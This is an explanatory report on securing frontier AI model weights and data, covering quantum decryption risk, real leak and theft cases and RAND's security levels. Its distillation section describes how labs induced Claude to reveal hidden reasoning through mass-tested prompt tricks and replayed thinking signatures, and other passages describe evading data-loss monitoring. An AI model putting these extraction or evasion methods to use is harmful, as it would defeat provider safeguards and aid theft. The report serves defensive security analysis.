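# Protecting frontier AI model weights and training data from theft and from future decryption

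## What an AI lab has to protect, and how encrypted data can be read later

A frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. AI labs, the companies that build these models, produce the weights by training the model on large amounts of text and other data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Labs also hold their training data, records of what their users typed, and many unpublished techniques. Nearly all of this is stored in files, which a thief can copy without the owner losing them or noticing.

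A lab can lose a file in two ways. An intruder or a dishonest employee may copy it out of the lab's systems, which security engineers call exfiltration. An eavesdropper may instead record the encrypted file as it crosses a network and read it years later, if someone has found a way to break the encryption by then. Guards, passwords and monitoring work against an intruder, but once an eavesdropper has recorded a file, only the encryption used at the time protects it. A codebreaking machine that nobody has built yet could therefore expose data sent this week.

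### The assets and who would want them

| Asset | What it consists of | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers learned in training | States and rival firms that want the capability without paying for the training; criminals who want a model without its maker's restrictions |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved during training, with the working state of the training algorithm | The same parties, above all a rival able to carry the training further |
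| Training data | Text, images and code that the lab scraped, bought or commissioned | Rival labs; anyone looking for private or licensed material in it |
| User logs | Prompts, uploaded files and the model's answers | Intelligence services, blackmailers, competitors of the lab's business customers |
| Algorithmic know-how | The model's design, training code, results of experiments | Rival labs and states with their own computing clusters |
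| Keys | Short secret numbers that decrypt files or sign software | Anyone who is after the rest |

The US research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, ranked the weights as the first thing to protect, partly because they are expensive to produce. Weights condense the data, improvements in method and computing time that went into training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only hardware to run the model and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that use the weights), which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A stolen copy also runs without the monitoring that a lab applies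 to its own service.

RAND also judged the weights easier to defend than the other assets. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture, and it is small enough for any of them to memorize. Much training data comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, so the lab never had sole control of it. That argument is weaker for data that a lab pays specialists to write, and it fails for user logs, which may exist nowhere else and whose exposure harms customers more than the lab. A lab can train a better model after one is stolen, but it can do little for a client whose legal or medical questions have become public.

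Keys have no value of their own, but they are the easiest item on the list to move out of the network. A key for the strongest common cipher is 32 bytes long, so sending one out would not set off an alarm that detects large transfers.

### One set of weights, from training to use

Security engineers describe data as at rest when it is in storage, in transit when it is moving over a network, and in use when a chip is computing with it. Model weights pass through all three states, and their size affects how easily someone can steal them.

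Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral announced in October 2026, makes a convenient yardstick because its size is public. It has 1.05 trillion parameters (the individual weights), according to the technical documentation cited in Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas para rivalizar com EUA* (2026). At two bytes each, a common precision, that comes to:

1.05 × 10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2.1 × 10¹² bytes = 2.1 terabytes (TB)

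One ordinary hard disk holds that much, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in about 28 minutes. The model uses only 49 billion of its parameters for any one piece of text, but which ones it uses varies, so an incomplete copy is of little use. Mistral lists this model as open-weight, meaning that the company releases the weights, so nobody has to steal it. But suppose a lab trained a model of the same size and wanted to keep it secret.

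Training runs on a cluster of thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. The chips hold the weights in memory while the machines constantly exchange results over the cluster's internal network. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs hardware benchmarks, explains that all the machines must work from the same weights, so one broken part stalls the whole run. The lab therefore saves checkpoints from which it can restart training. Using Meta's record of 419 failures in 54 days on 16,000 accelerators, MLCommons modelled how often a lab should save and arrived at one checkpoint every 9.3 minutes.

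A checkpoint is much larger than the weights alone. MLCommons puts one for a trillion-parameter model at 15 TB, of which 13.2 TB is optimizer state. This is the running record that the training algorithm keeps for each weight to decide how far to move it next. Slides from OpenSFS (2026), a non-profit group for open-source file systems, give 18 TB for a model of the same nominal size. The rule of thumb in *storage for LLM training*, a reference page on storage systems, is 16 bytes per parameter, or 16.8 TB for 1.05 trillion parameters. A thief who only wants to run the model can discard the optimizer state and keep the remaining 2 TB or so, so the differences between these estimates hardly matter in that case.

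The number of copies matters more. In a survey of 40 large training runs, VAST Data's *optimizing checkpoint bandwidth for llm training* counted more than 85,000 checkpoints, or an average of over 2,000 per run. VAST sells storage, but its count is consistent with the failure rates. A lab that kept only one checkpoint in twenty would still have about a hundred versions of the model at the end of a run, and the late ones would be nearly as good as the finished model. RAND therefore treats gathering all copies onto a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls.

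The finished weights go into storage, where they are data "at rest." RAND defines five security levels, ranked by how capable an attacker a lab could probably stop. It lists encryption of stored weights even at the lowest level, and from the second level up it expects the lab to keep the keys in a separate key management system.

A lab also has to move its weights between sites. RAND names five settings in which a lab must protect the weights: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Each move between sites sends the complete model over a line, and someone else may be able to tap that line where it runs outside the lab's buildings. User logs are more exposed to interception because customers' prompts usually reach the lab across the public internet, while a lab can choose to send its weights over private links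 only.

Ordinary encryption can't protect the weights while the model is running, because the accelerators at the serving site have to compute with them unencrypted. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted in memory and shield it from the machine's operator, partly protects them during this step. RAND recommends it, where available, only for labs that expect attacks by leading state-sponsored groups.

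### Encryption on a line that others can record

A symmetric cipher, which encrypts and decrypts with the same secret key, does most of the encryption on a network connection. The usual one is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, with keys of 128 or 256 bits. The review *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) reports that two decades of intensive analysis have produced no practical attack on the full cipher. An eavesdropper therefore has to try keys, of which there are 2¹²⁸ or 2²⁵⁶.

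But the two machines need the same key before they can start, and if one sent it to the other, anyone monitoring the connection could read it. Diffie-Hellman key exchange lets them agree on a key without sending it. Its modern form uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding one point to another. Both sides know a public starting point G, and "aG" means the sum of a copies of G.

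1. The storage site picks a random secret number a and sends the point A = aG.
2. The serving site picks a random secret number b and sends the point B = bG.
3. The storage site computes aB and the serving site computes bA. Both arrive at the same point, because a(bG) = b(aG) = abG.

An eavesdropper sees G, A and B. The only known way to compute abG from these is to work out a from A or b from B, and on a 256-bit curve the best known method takes an ordinary computer about 2¹²⁸ steps. The two sites use a fixed public procedure to turn the shared point into an AES key for this one connection, called the session key. The opening exchange of messages is called the handshake. In 2024 almost all web traffic relied on one version of this exchange, X25519, according to *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) by Cloudflare, which carries a large share of that traffic.

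Diffie-Hellman doesn't let either side verify who is at the other end. An attacker in the middle could run a separate exchange with each site and read everything while passing the messages along. Digital signatures prevent this. The server signs the handshake with a long-term private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate signed by a trusted authority confirms who owns that public key. The common signature schemes are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and ECDSA, which uses elliptic curves.

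Well-designed protocols pick fresh values of a and b for every session and delete them afterwards. This provides forward secrecy, which means that a thief who steals the server's signing key next year can impersonate the server from then on but cannot open last year's recordings, because the signing key was not used to make the session keys. Older web connections often lacked this protection. The browser encrypted the session key with the server's long-term RSA key, so anyone who obtained that key could open every recorded session. Forward secrecy does not protect against someone who can solve the underlying mathematics, because the recording contains both A and B.

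### What a quantum computer would break

A quantum computer calculates with quantum states, which can represent many values at once and interfere with one another like waves. This doesn't help with most tasks, but it helps a great deal with finding the period of a function, the interval at which its values repeat. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that breaking the public-key methods now in use reduces to finding a period.

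For the exchange above, consider the function f(x, y) = xG + yA. Because A = aG, raising x by a and lowering y by 1 leaves the result unchanged, so the function repeats with a period that contains the secret a. An ordinary computer has no fast way to find this period. Shor's algorithm finds it by evaluating the function over a superposition of inputs and using interference to bring out the period, in a number of steps that grows only as a modest power of the key length. A similar method factors the large numbers behind RSA. Longer keys therefore add little protection, and Mothukuri and Parizi put the remaining security of RSA and elliptic curves against a quantum computer running these attacks at zero. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) sets out how the US standards institute NIST expects to move from the vulnerable standards to replacements,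 including the key exchange ML-KEM. No existing quantum computer is large or reliable enough to run the attack on real keys. One that could is called a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, or CRQC.

AES has no such hidden period. The best general quantum attack on it is Grover's algorithm, which searches N possibilities in about √N steps. Textbooks therefore halve the key length, and Mothukuri and Parizi likewise rate AES-128 at 64 bits of security against a quantum attacker. Cloudflare says it is a misconception that everyone must therefore double their key lengths, and the arithmetic supports this because Grover's steps have to run one after another. At an assumed speed of a million steps per second, a machine would need more than half a million years for 2⁶⁴ steps. Sharing the search among a million such machines would make it only a thousand times faster, so it would still take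 almost six centuries. AES-256 would require 2¹²⁸ steps, or some 10²⁵ years on a single machine. The cipher protecting a 2.1 TB transfer is therefore safe from any known quantum attack, but the handshake that produced its key is a weak point.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

An attacker who expects a CRQC to exist one day can begin work without one:

1. **Record.** The attacker taps a cable, or gets traffic to pass through a network under their control, and stores both the handshake and the ciphertext that follows. The handshake is a few kilobytes. Without it the terabytes of ciphertext are worthless.
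2. **Wait.** Storage is the only requirement.
3. **Recover the session key.** With a CRQC, the attacker runs Shor's algorithm on A to obtain a, computes aB, and puts the result through the same public procedure that the two sites used.
4. **Read.** The attacker decrypts the file with AES exactly as the intended recipient did.

Forward secrecy still makes more work for the attacker at the third step, because each session needs its own run of Shor's algorithm. If a lab splits a transfer over many connections, each with a separate handshake, the attacker needs more runs to decrypt all of it.

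Recording encrypted traffic is feasible. Mothukuri and Parizi describe two routing incidents that sent traffic through foreign networks. In April 2020, the Russian operator Rostelecom announced itself for an hour as the route to more than 8,000 blocks of internet addresses, including some of Google's and Amazon's. In June 2019, a Swiss data centre's routing error sent European mobile traffic through China Telecom for over two hours. Misconfiguration can explain such events, and neither shows that anyone kept a copy of the traffic. Earlier US guidance warned only that adversaries may be harvesting encrypted data. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency claimed that they already are, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The magazine's account cites no specific case, so the claim rests on the agency's authority.

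Better encryption protects only later traffic, not traffic that has already been recorded. A lab can make some recorded secrets useless by replacing them. In its own migration plan, Cloudflare (2026) advises replacing every password and access token that has passed through a vulnerable system. A lab has no equivalent remedy for weights or conversations.

Signatures are vulnerable in a different way from encryption. A machine uses them to check, when it connects, that it is dealing with the right party. A CRQC built in ten years could forge the signature on a handshake from today, but the forgery would be useless because that connection would be long over. The forger needs a working CRQC while some system still accepts the old signatures, so a lab that replaces its signature schemes before then loses nothing. If the lab is late, the damage may be worse than a leak. ITPro's *G7 sounds alarm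 on quantum cyber threats* reports a warning from the G7's cybersecurity working group that an attacker with a CRQC could impersonate trusted parties and compromise equipment. An attacker who gets into a lab's systems that way can take the current weights without having recorded any traffic beforehand.

Hardware complicates the timing because many devices check the signature on their own firmware with a public key that the manufacturer fixed in the chip, and some will still be running when a CRQC arrives. The NSA wants quantum-resistant firmware signatures given priority in new purchases, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, since the signatures may be difficult or impossible to update later.

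## Recorded thefts and leaks of weights, code and data

AI companies and their suppliers have lost weights, chip designs, customer records and passwords. In most of the public cases, the person responsible used access that a company had granted or a stolen credential. The strength of the evidence varies, from an 11-day US jury trial in one case to a single company's account in several others.

### Leaked weights

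In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, where anyone could download them. Because the leak was public, Meta did not need to detect it. The company asked websites to remove their copies but could not remove those on private disks, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. Two US senators wrote to Meta in June to ask how the leak had happened. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for the public to download. At two bytes per parameter, the largest LLaMA model takes up 130 gigabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model.

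Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had posted a compressed copy of an older model. Mistral had given that customer a working copy, and the LLaMA files probably also came from someone who had been given access, an approved applicant. A lab that installs its model on another organisation's premises risks the same kind of leak.

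Intruders have taken weights at least once. In October 2022 someone broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells story and image generators, and its image models were soon circulating online. The loss was modest because NovelAI had adapted the models from Stable Diffusion, which was already free to download. No public report describes an intruder taking the weights of a frontier model. After an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face, a site that hosts openly released models, did not list weights among its losses, according to *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* in The Indian Express.

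### Designs taken from OpenAI and Google

Early in 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and took details of the company's designs. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners and was probably a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024. How the hacker got in has never been made public.

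Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on its AI supercomputers. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, and a custom networking component; the charges did not concern model weights. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors cited more than 500 files at trial; an indictment from 2025 had alleged more than 1,000.

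According to prosecutors' first indictment, of March 2024, Ding avoided Google's monitoring by pasting text from the original files into the Notes application on his company laptop, saving the notes as PDFs and uploading those. Meanwhile, he founded a company in China called Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. While he was there promoting it, an intern used his identity card at Google so that he would seem to be in the office. After learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive, Google searched his network history and discovered the uploads in December 2023, 19 months after the first one.

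A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release. The prison term exceeded the standard range of zero to six months but was far below the maximum of ten years per trade-secret count that the US Department of Justice cited. Ding must also repay about $189,000 and pay a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today (2026) gives it as $25,000. In October the US imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five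 Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The jury saw more than 2,000 pages of stolen material. That many pages fit into a few ordinary email attachments, and Ding spread the uploads over almost a year, so a monitor for large transfers would not have flagged them. Someone copying two terabytes of weights would have much more trouble staying under the monitor's threshold. The case is therefore better evidence about the theft of know-how than about the theft of models.

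### Contractors and software suppliers

Labs pay outside firms to write training material and run parts of their software, and those firms hold data the labs want to keep private. Scale AI hires people to write and grade training examples. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale had kept thousands of pages of project documents for clients including Google, Meta and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open. Scale switched off public sharing and promised to investigate.

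Five months later an attacker copied a dataset from Mixpanel, a company that measures how people use websites. The dataset contained names, email addresses and approximate locations of people with OpenAI developer accounts. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said the attacker had obtained no conversations, passwords or keys.

Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training data for AI labs, confirmed a breach in March 2026. The attackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source program that many companies use to connect to AI models. Wired reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor. It is unclear how much training material the attackers obtained.

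Attackers also steal credentials from suppliers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including several by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. These affiliates stole companies' AI API keys (the secret strings that let a program use a paid AI service) from those companies' software suppliers. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. One member used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code.

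In another intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. Anthropic names no AI lab among the victims, but labs keep code and checkpoints in similar cloud environments, and three hours leaves little time to notice an intruder.

### Copying a model's behaviour through paid access

A competitor can acquire some of a model's abilities without taking any files from the lab. In distillation, a developer collects a strong "teacher" model's answers to many questions and trains a weaker "student" model to imitate them. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The student has its own weights, so distillation differs from recovering the teacher's weights through its public interface, which researchers have tried in experiments.

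Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said in February 2026 that Chinese companies were distilling their models in coordinated campaigns, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic, which has published the most detail, does not sell access to its model Claude in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how labs there bought access through resellers, who open accounts in bulk under false identities and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

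| Lab | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
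| SenseTime | – | no count |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, though they cover different periods. They also exceed what Anthropic knew in early summer. Kundu reported in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that Anthropic had attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba in a letter to two senators dated 10 June.

Most of these labs wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its answer, because a model learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone. Alibaba's operators added the same instruction to every request to make Claude include its reasoning in the visible reply. They saved the replies and turned them into training examples for three versions of Alibaba's model Qwen. Another lab sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, and the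 lab then used the successful tricks at scale.

Anthropic recognised the campaigns by their volume and repetitiveness. It attributed them to particular labs through internet addresses, payment methods and request metadata. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when it released a new Claude model during that time, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

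The investigation also uncovered a leak of user logs. Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' output. Xiaomi replayed its customers' saved sessions through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic therefore received material that these customers had never meant to send it, including working credentials for a Russian government database and footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu.

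All the counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the labs it accuses and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. Two other sources support parts of its account. Santage's *NSA Names Six Chinese AI Labs Distilling US Frontier Models* (2026) reports that on 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. Five of the six are also on Anthropic's list. The agencies may have relied partly on what the American labs told them, so this is not fully independent confirmation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found researchers describing the practice openly, as reported in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for instance, built 10,750 bilingual training examples from about 5,000 selected answers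 by OpenAI's o1. The documents show that distillation is common in China, but they contain little evidence of false accounts or stolen payment cards.

It is harder to tell how much capability the labs gained, because the number of exchanges reflects their effort but not how good the resulting student model was. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than these labs collected. NDTV notes that the method cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities and does not remove the need for advanced chips. Both can be true, since a student model may become much better at programming and still trail its teacher overall.

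The legal position is also unsettled. Distillation is not in itself illegal, though using stolen cards and keys or breaking a service's terms raises separate legal questions. When US officials raised the matter in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no commitments. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October Washington had not put any of the accused companies on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, for distillation. Sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said that by late November new chip restrictions and the crackdown on distillation were together threatening the development of Chinese models.

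Controls on stored weights do not prevent distillation. If each of Alibaba's exchanges returned four kilobytes of text, a low assumption for programming work, the total would be about 600 gigabytes. A lab can cap the data leaving the servers that hold its weights (an egress limit), but this text left as model output, which is what the lab sells to customers.

### The cases by route and by asset

| Route | Case | Asset | How it came to light |
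|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–23 | Know-how: chip and supercomputer designs | Google learned of his Chinese company and searched its logs |
| Stolen credentials | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, 2025–26 | API keys, then other companies' data | Anthropic found the attackers using its service |
| Supplier | Scale AI, 2025 | Instructions and documents for training projects | Journalists opened the files |
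| Supplier | Mixpanel, 2025 | Account details of OpenAI's customers | Mixpanel noticed the intrusion and told OpenAI |
| Supplier | Mercor, 2026 | A training-data contractor's files; extent unclear | Mercor confirmed it |
| Ordinary access | Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | The leaker posted them |
| Ordinary access | Mistral, 2024 | Weights of an older model | The leaker posted them |
| Ordinary access | Distillation of Claude, 2026 | Model behaviour, including reasoning | Anthropic analysed its traffic |
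| Ordinary access | Requests forwarded by Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, 2026 | User logs | Anthropic found them in the same traffic |
| Not public | OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Know-how | The New York Times |
| Not public | NovelAI, 2022 | Weights and code | The files circulated online |

Some cases involved more than one route. The attackers stole the API keys from suppliers, and distillers used stolen keys alongside paid accounts.

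No public account of these cases describes anyone breaking a cipher or a key exchange, and most of the thieves had no reason to try. Ding was a Google engineer with permission to open the files he took, and the people who leaked LLaMA and Mistral's model had received copies they could run. A supplier that works with a lab's data generally needs it in readable form too.

Moonshot and DeepSeek came closest to defeating encryption. Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning from customers and instead returns a "thinking signature", which its servers use to look up the reasoning when the conversation continues. The two labs saved these signatures, opened new sessions and induced Claude to write out the reasoning again. Anthropic encrypts the hidden text, but the labs did not need the key because Anthropic's service recovered the text. With Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic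 stopped new API accounts from altering the parts of a conversation that precede the reasoning, which was a common way to get Claude to reveal it.

### Thefts that leave no public case

These cases don't show how often each kind of theft happens, because they came to light through a leaker who wanted an audience, a careless thief or an enormous volume of requests. An intelligence service that obtained a model's weights would run them on its own machines and tell nobody. Even Ding, an engineer working largely alone, went unnoticed for 19 months, and Google found him because he appeared before investors, not because an alarm went off. RAND lists many possible attacks on weights that do not appear in the public record, and nobody outside the labs and the intelligence services can tell whether attackers have never tried them, tried and failed, or succeeded secretly.

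Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He complained that the labs vet staff far less strictly than defence contractors do. His experience makes him a credible witness on vetting, but the article describes no incident that would support the 90% figure.

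Companies also decide which thefts to report, because breach-notification laws mostly protect personal data. OpenAI said one reason it did not publicly disclose the forum breach was that no customer data was taken. A lab that reports distillation can present itself as the victim of a foreign rival and strengthen the case for measures it favours, whereas a lab that admits its weights were stolen invites questions from customers, investors and regulators. The public record therefore probably overstates distillation's share of what labs have lost.

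Encrypted traffic recorded for later decryption would not appear among the known thefts. Tapping a cable outside a lab's premises leaves nothing in the lab's logs, and no stolen text can turn up until the recording can be decrypted. We would see no cases even if several states had been recording the labs' traffic for years, so the absence of cases hardly changes the odds that this is happening. Evidence that states intercept traffic in bulk comes from other sources and is not specific to AI labs.

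## Security levels and lab designs drawn up by experts

Recorded thefts reveal little about how a lab would fare against an intelligence service. A lab planning for such an attacker has to rely on the judgement of specialists, some of whom know from government work about operations that never became public. In 2024, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* used such specialists' judgements to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A cross-industry task force and RAND have since built on that scale.

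### How RAND rated the ways to steal weights

Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security posts. Four others used to work at such companies. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats.

With their help, the researchers compiled a list of attack vectors, meaning single techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights. Most vectors qualified because someone had already used them against a real system. The researchers also admitted a few that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge, or that several experts said they knew from cases outside the public record. The list has 38 vectors in nine categories:

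| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that the lab has not updated; using flaws unknown to the software's maker |
| Stealing or misusing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff; cracking passwords |
| Undermining the access controls | 4 | Finding a flaw in their encryption; planting a backdoor |
| Bypassing the access controls | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
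| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning software; distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps; reading a chip's electromagnetic emissions |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising equipment or code that the lab buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; getting an agent hired |

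The experts then estimated how likely different attackers were to succeed with each vector. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The last column below shows its ratings of each class for one vector, eavesdropping and wiretaps.

| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget, up to | Chance of success by wiretap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Up to 20% |
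| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Up to 20% |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | 20–40% |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups on standard operations | 100 people, a year | $10 million | 60–80% |
| OC5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | Over 80% |

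Unlike the crime syndicates in OC3, insiders start with access, but they have far less money and expertise. The jump from OC3 to OC4 comes from RAND's definitions, which give OC4 attackers state resources such as the ability to intercept communications infrastructure.

RAND circulated draft scores, revised them, and held workshops where the experts could debate them. The final scores run from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (over 80%). They are rough summaries of opinion, because some experts gave only ranges or comments, and most commented on fewer than half of the vectors. The researchers discarded estimates that known cases contradicted.

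The wiretap percentages are for an average technology company with SL1 protections. RAND does not expect a lab to encrypt its network traffic by default until SL2, so the percentages do not estimate whether a state could read well-encrypted traffic. They also reflect what attackers could do in 2024, and the list has no separate vector for recording traffic and decrypting it years later.

An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the thief, even when other steps have to follow, so no score is the chance of losing the weights. A theft that needs three steps, each with a 70% chance of success, works about one time in three (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). But an attacker who makes ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance, succeeds at least once 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). RAND says the top states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

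RAND rates people as a weaker point than cryptography. It estimates that an OC3 attacker has a 60–80% chance of succeeding through bribery and a 20–40% chance through a flaw in the encryption or authentication of the access controls. For an OC5 attacker, the chances are over 80% and 40–60%.

### What a lab adds at each level

Each security level corresponds to the attacker class with the same number, so a lab at SL3 could probably stop crime syndicates and insiders. Each level also requires all the measures from the levels below it.

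SL1 is close to what a company gets from a reputable cloud provider and standard security products, such as a second factor at login, regular updates and access logs. RAND advises against home-made security tools at this stage because they are more likely to introduce flaws than fix them. At SL2 the lab keeps weights on servers and never on laptops, tracks copies across its network, encrypts weights in transit, and pays outsiders to test its defences. SL2 does not cover thefts by insiders, such as Linwei Ding's at Google, although insiders are one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level.

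At SL3 the lab has to assume that an attacker already has some way in, as an employee or through a software flaw that nobody else knows about. It moves the weights into central storage on dedicated machines and cuts the number of people with access. Those who still need the model use it through a narrow software interface that makes copying the weights difficult. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The lab also runs an insider-threat programme, sets up honeypots (decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them) and hires an elite outside team to attack it, giving the team access to its designs and code. It checks its whole supply chain, including the suppliers of its air conditioners.

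From SL4 upwards, RAND no longer relies on software alone at the critical points. The lab isolates the weight storage and caps its output rate in hardware, so an intruder who controls the software can't raise the cap. Confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs. The lab also audits the code inside its hardware, vets its investors, and regularly tests its defences by trying to steal its own weights.

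SL5 requires the weights to be kept on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use. A supervisor accompanies everyone who enters the facility. Software and hardware come from the lab itself or from an extremely reliable supplier. The model has to take the same time for every computation, since timing differences can leak information about what the chip is doing. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

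RAND wrote in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5, partly because the equipment did not exist. It recommended developing something for models similar to the hardware security modules in which banks and certificate authorities keep their keys. These are sealed devices that use a key without revealing it.

RAND used the scores to help decide the security level at which each measure belongs. In principle, a defence is added at the first level whose attacker class scores above 1 on the relevant attack vector, which for wiretaps would be SL3. In practice, RAND put encrypted transport at SL2 and eavesdropping-resistant storage at SL4, because it also considered the experts' comments and how measures work together.

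### How much the ratings can establish

RAND did not test its security levels by attacking labs at each level, so the levels are more useful for identifying a weak lab than for certifying a strong one. A lab that lacks a measure nearly every expert expects at SL2 has probably overlooked something, but a thief may still get into a lab that has every measure listed for SL4 by using a route that is not among the 38 that RAND identified.

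The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and on what attackers up to OC3 can do. They disagreed much more about state attackers, physical intrusion, espionage and side channels (leaks through timing, power use or emissions). A middling score for OC5 may therefore combine the views of some who think an attack is easy and others who think it nearly impossible. The experts also agreed more on which measures belong in a level than on which contribute most to security, so a lab that can't adopt all of them gets little guidance on what to leave out.

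Public evidence can't easily settle these disagreements. Many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of publicly known attacks would make states look weaker than they are. This is a good reason to ask people with inside knowledge, but outsiders cannot check their answers.

In 2024 RAND gave distillation a 20–40% chance of success for OC3 and OC4 attackers and 40–60% for OC5, and noted that the technique could change very rapidly. Anthropic has since reported that Chinese companies distilled Claude at scale, which makes RAND's estimate look low, although outsiders don't know how closely the resulting models match Claude.

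Many of the same people worked on these expert documents, so the later ones do not independently confirm the first. Two people who wrote the 2024 report also wrote RAND's 2026 report on algorithms. Three security executives, Jason Clinton, Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables, contributed to both the 2024 report and the task force's standard. Some contributors also have a commercial interest. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* names the company's chief executive, Dan Lahav, as a co-author of the RAND report, and Irregular, which works on AI security, gains if labs spend more on it. Staff at the labs have the opposite incentive, to favour measures that their employers will accept.

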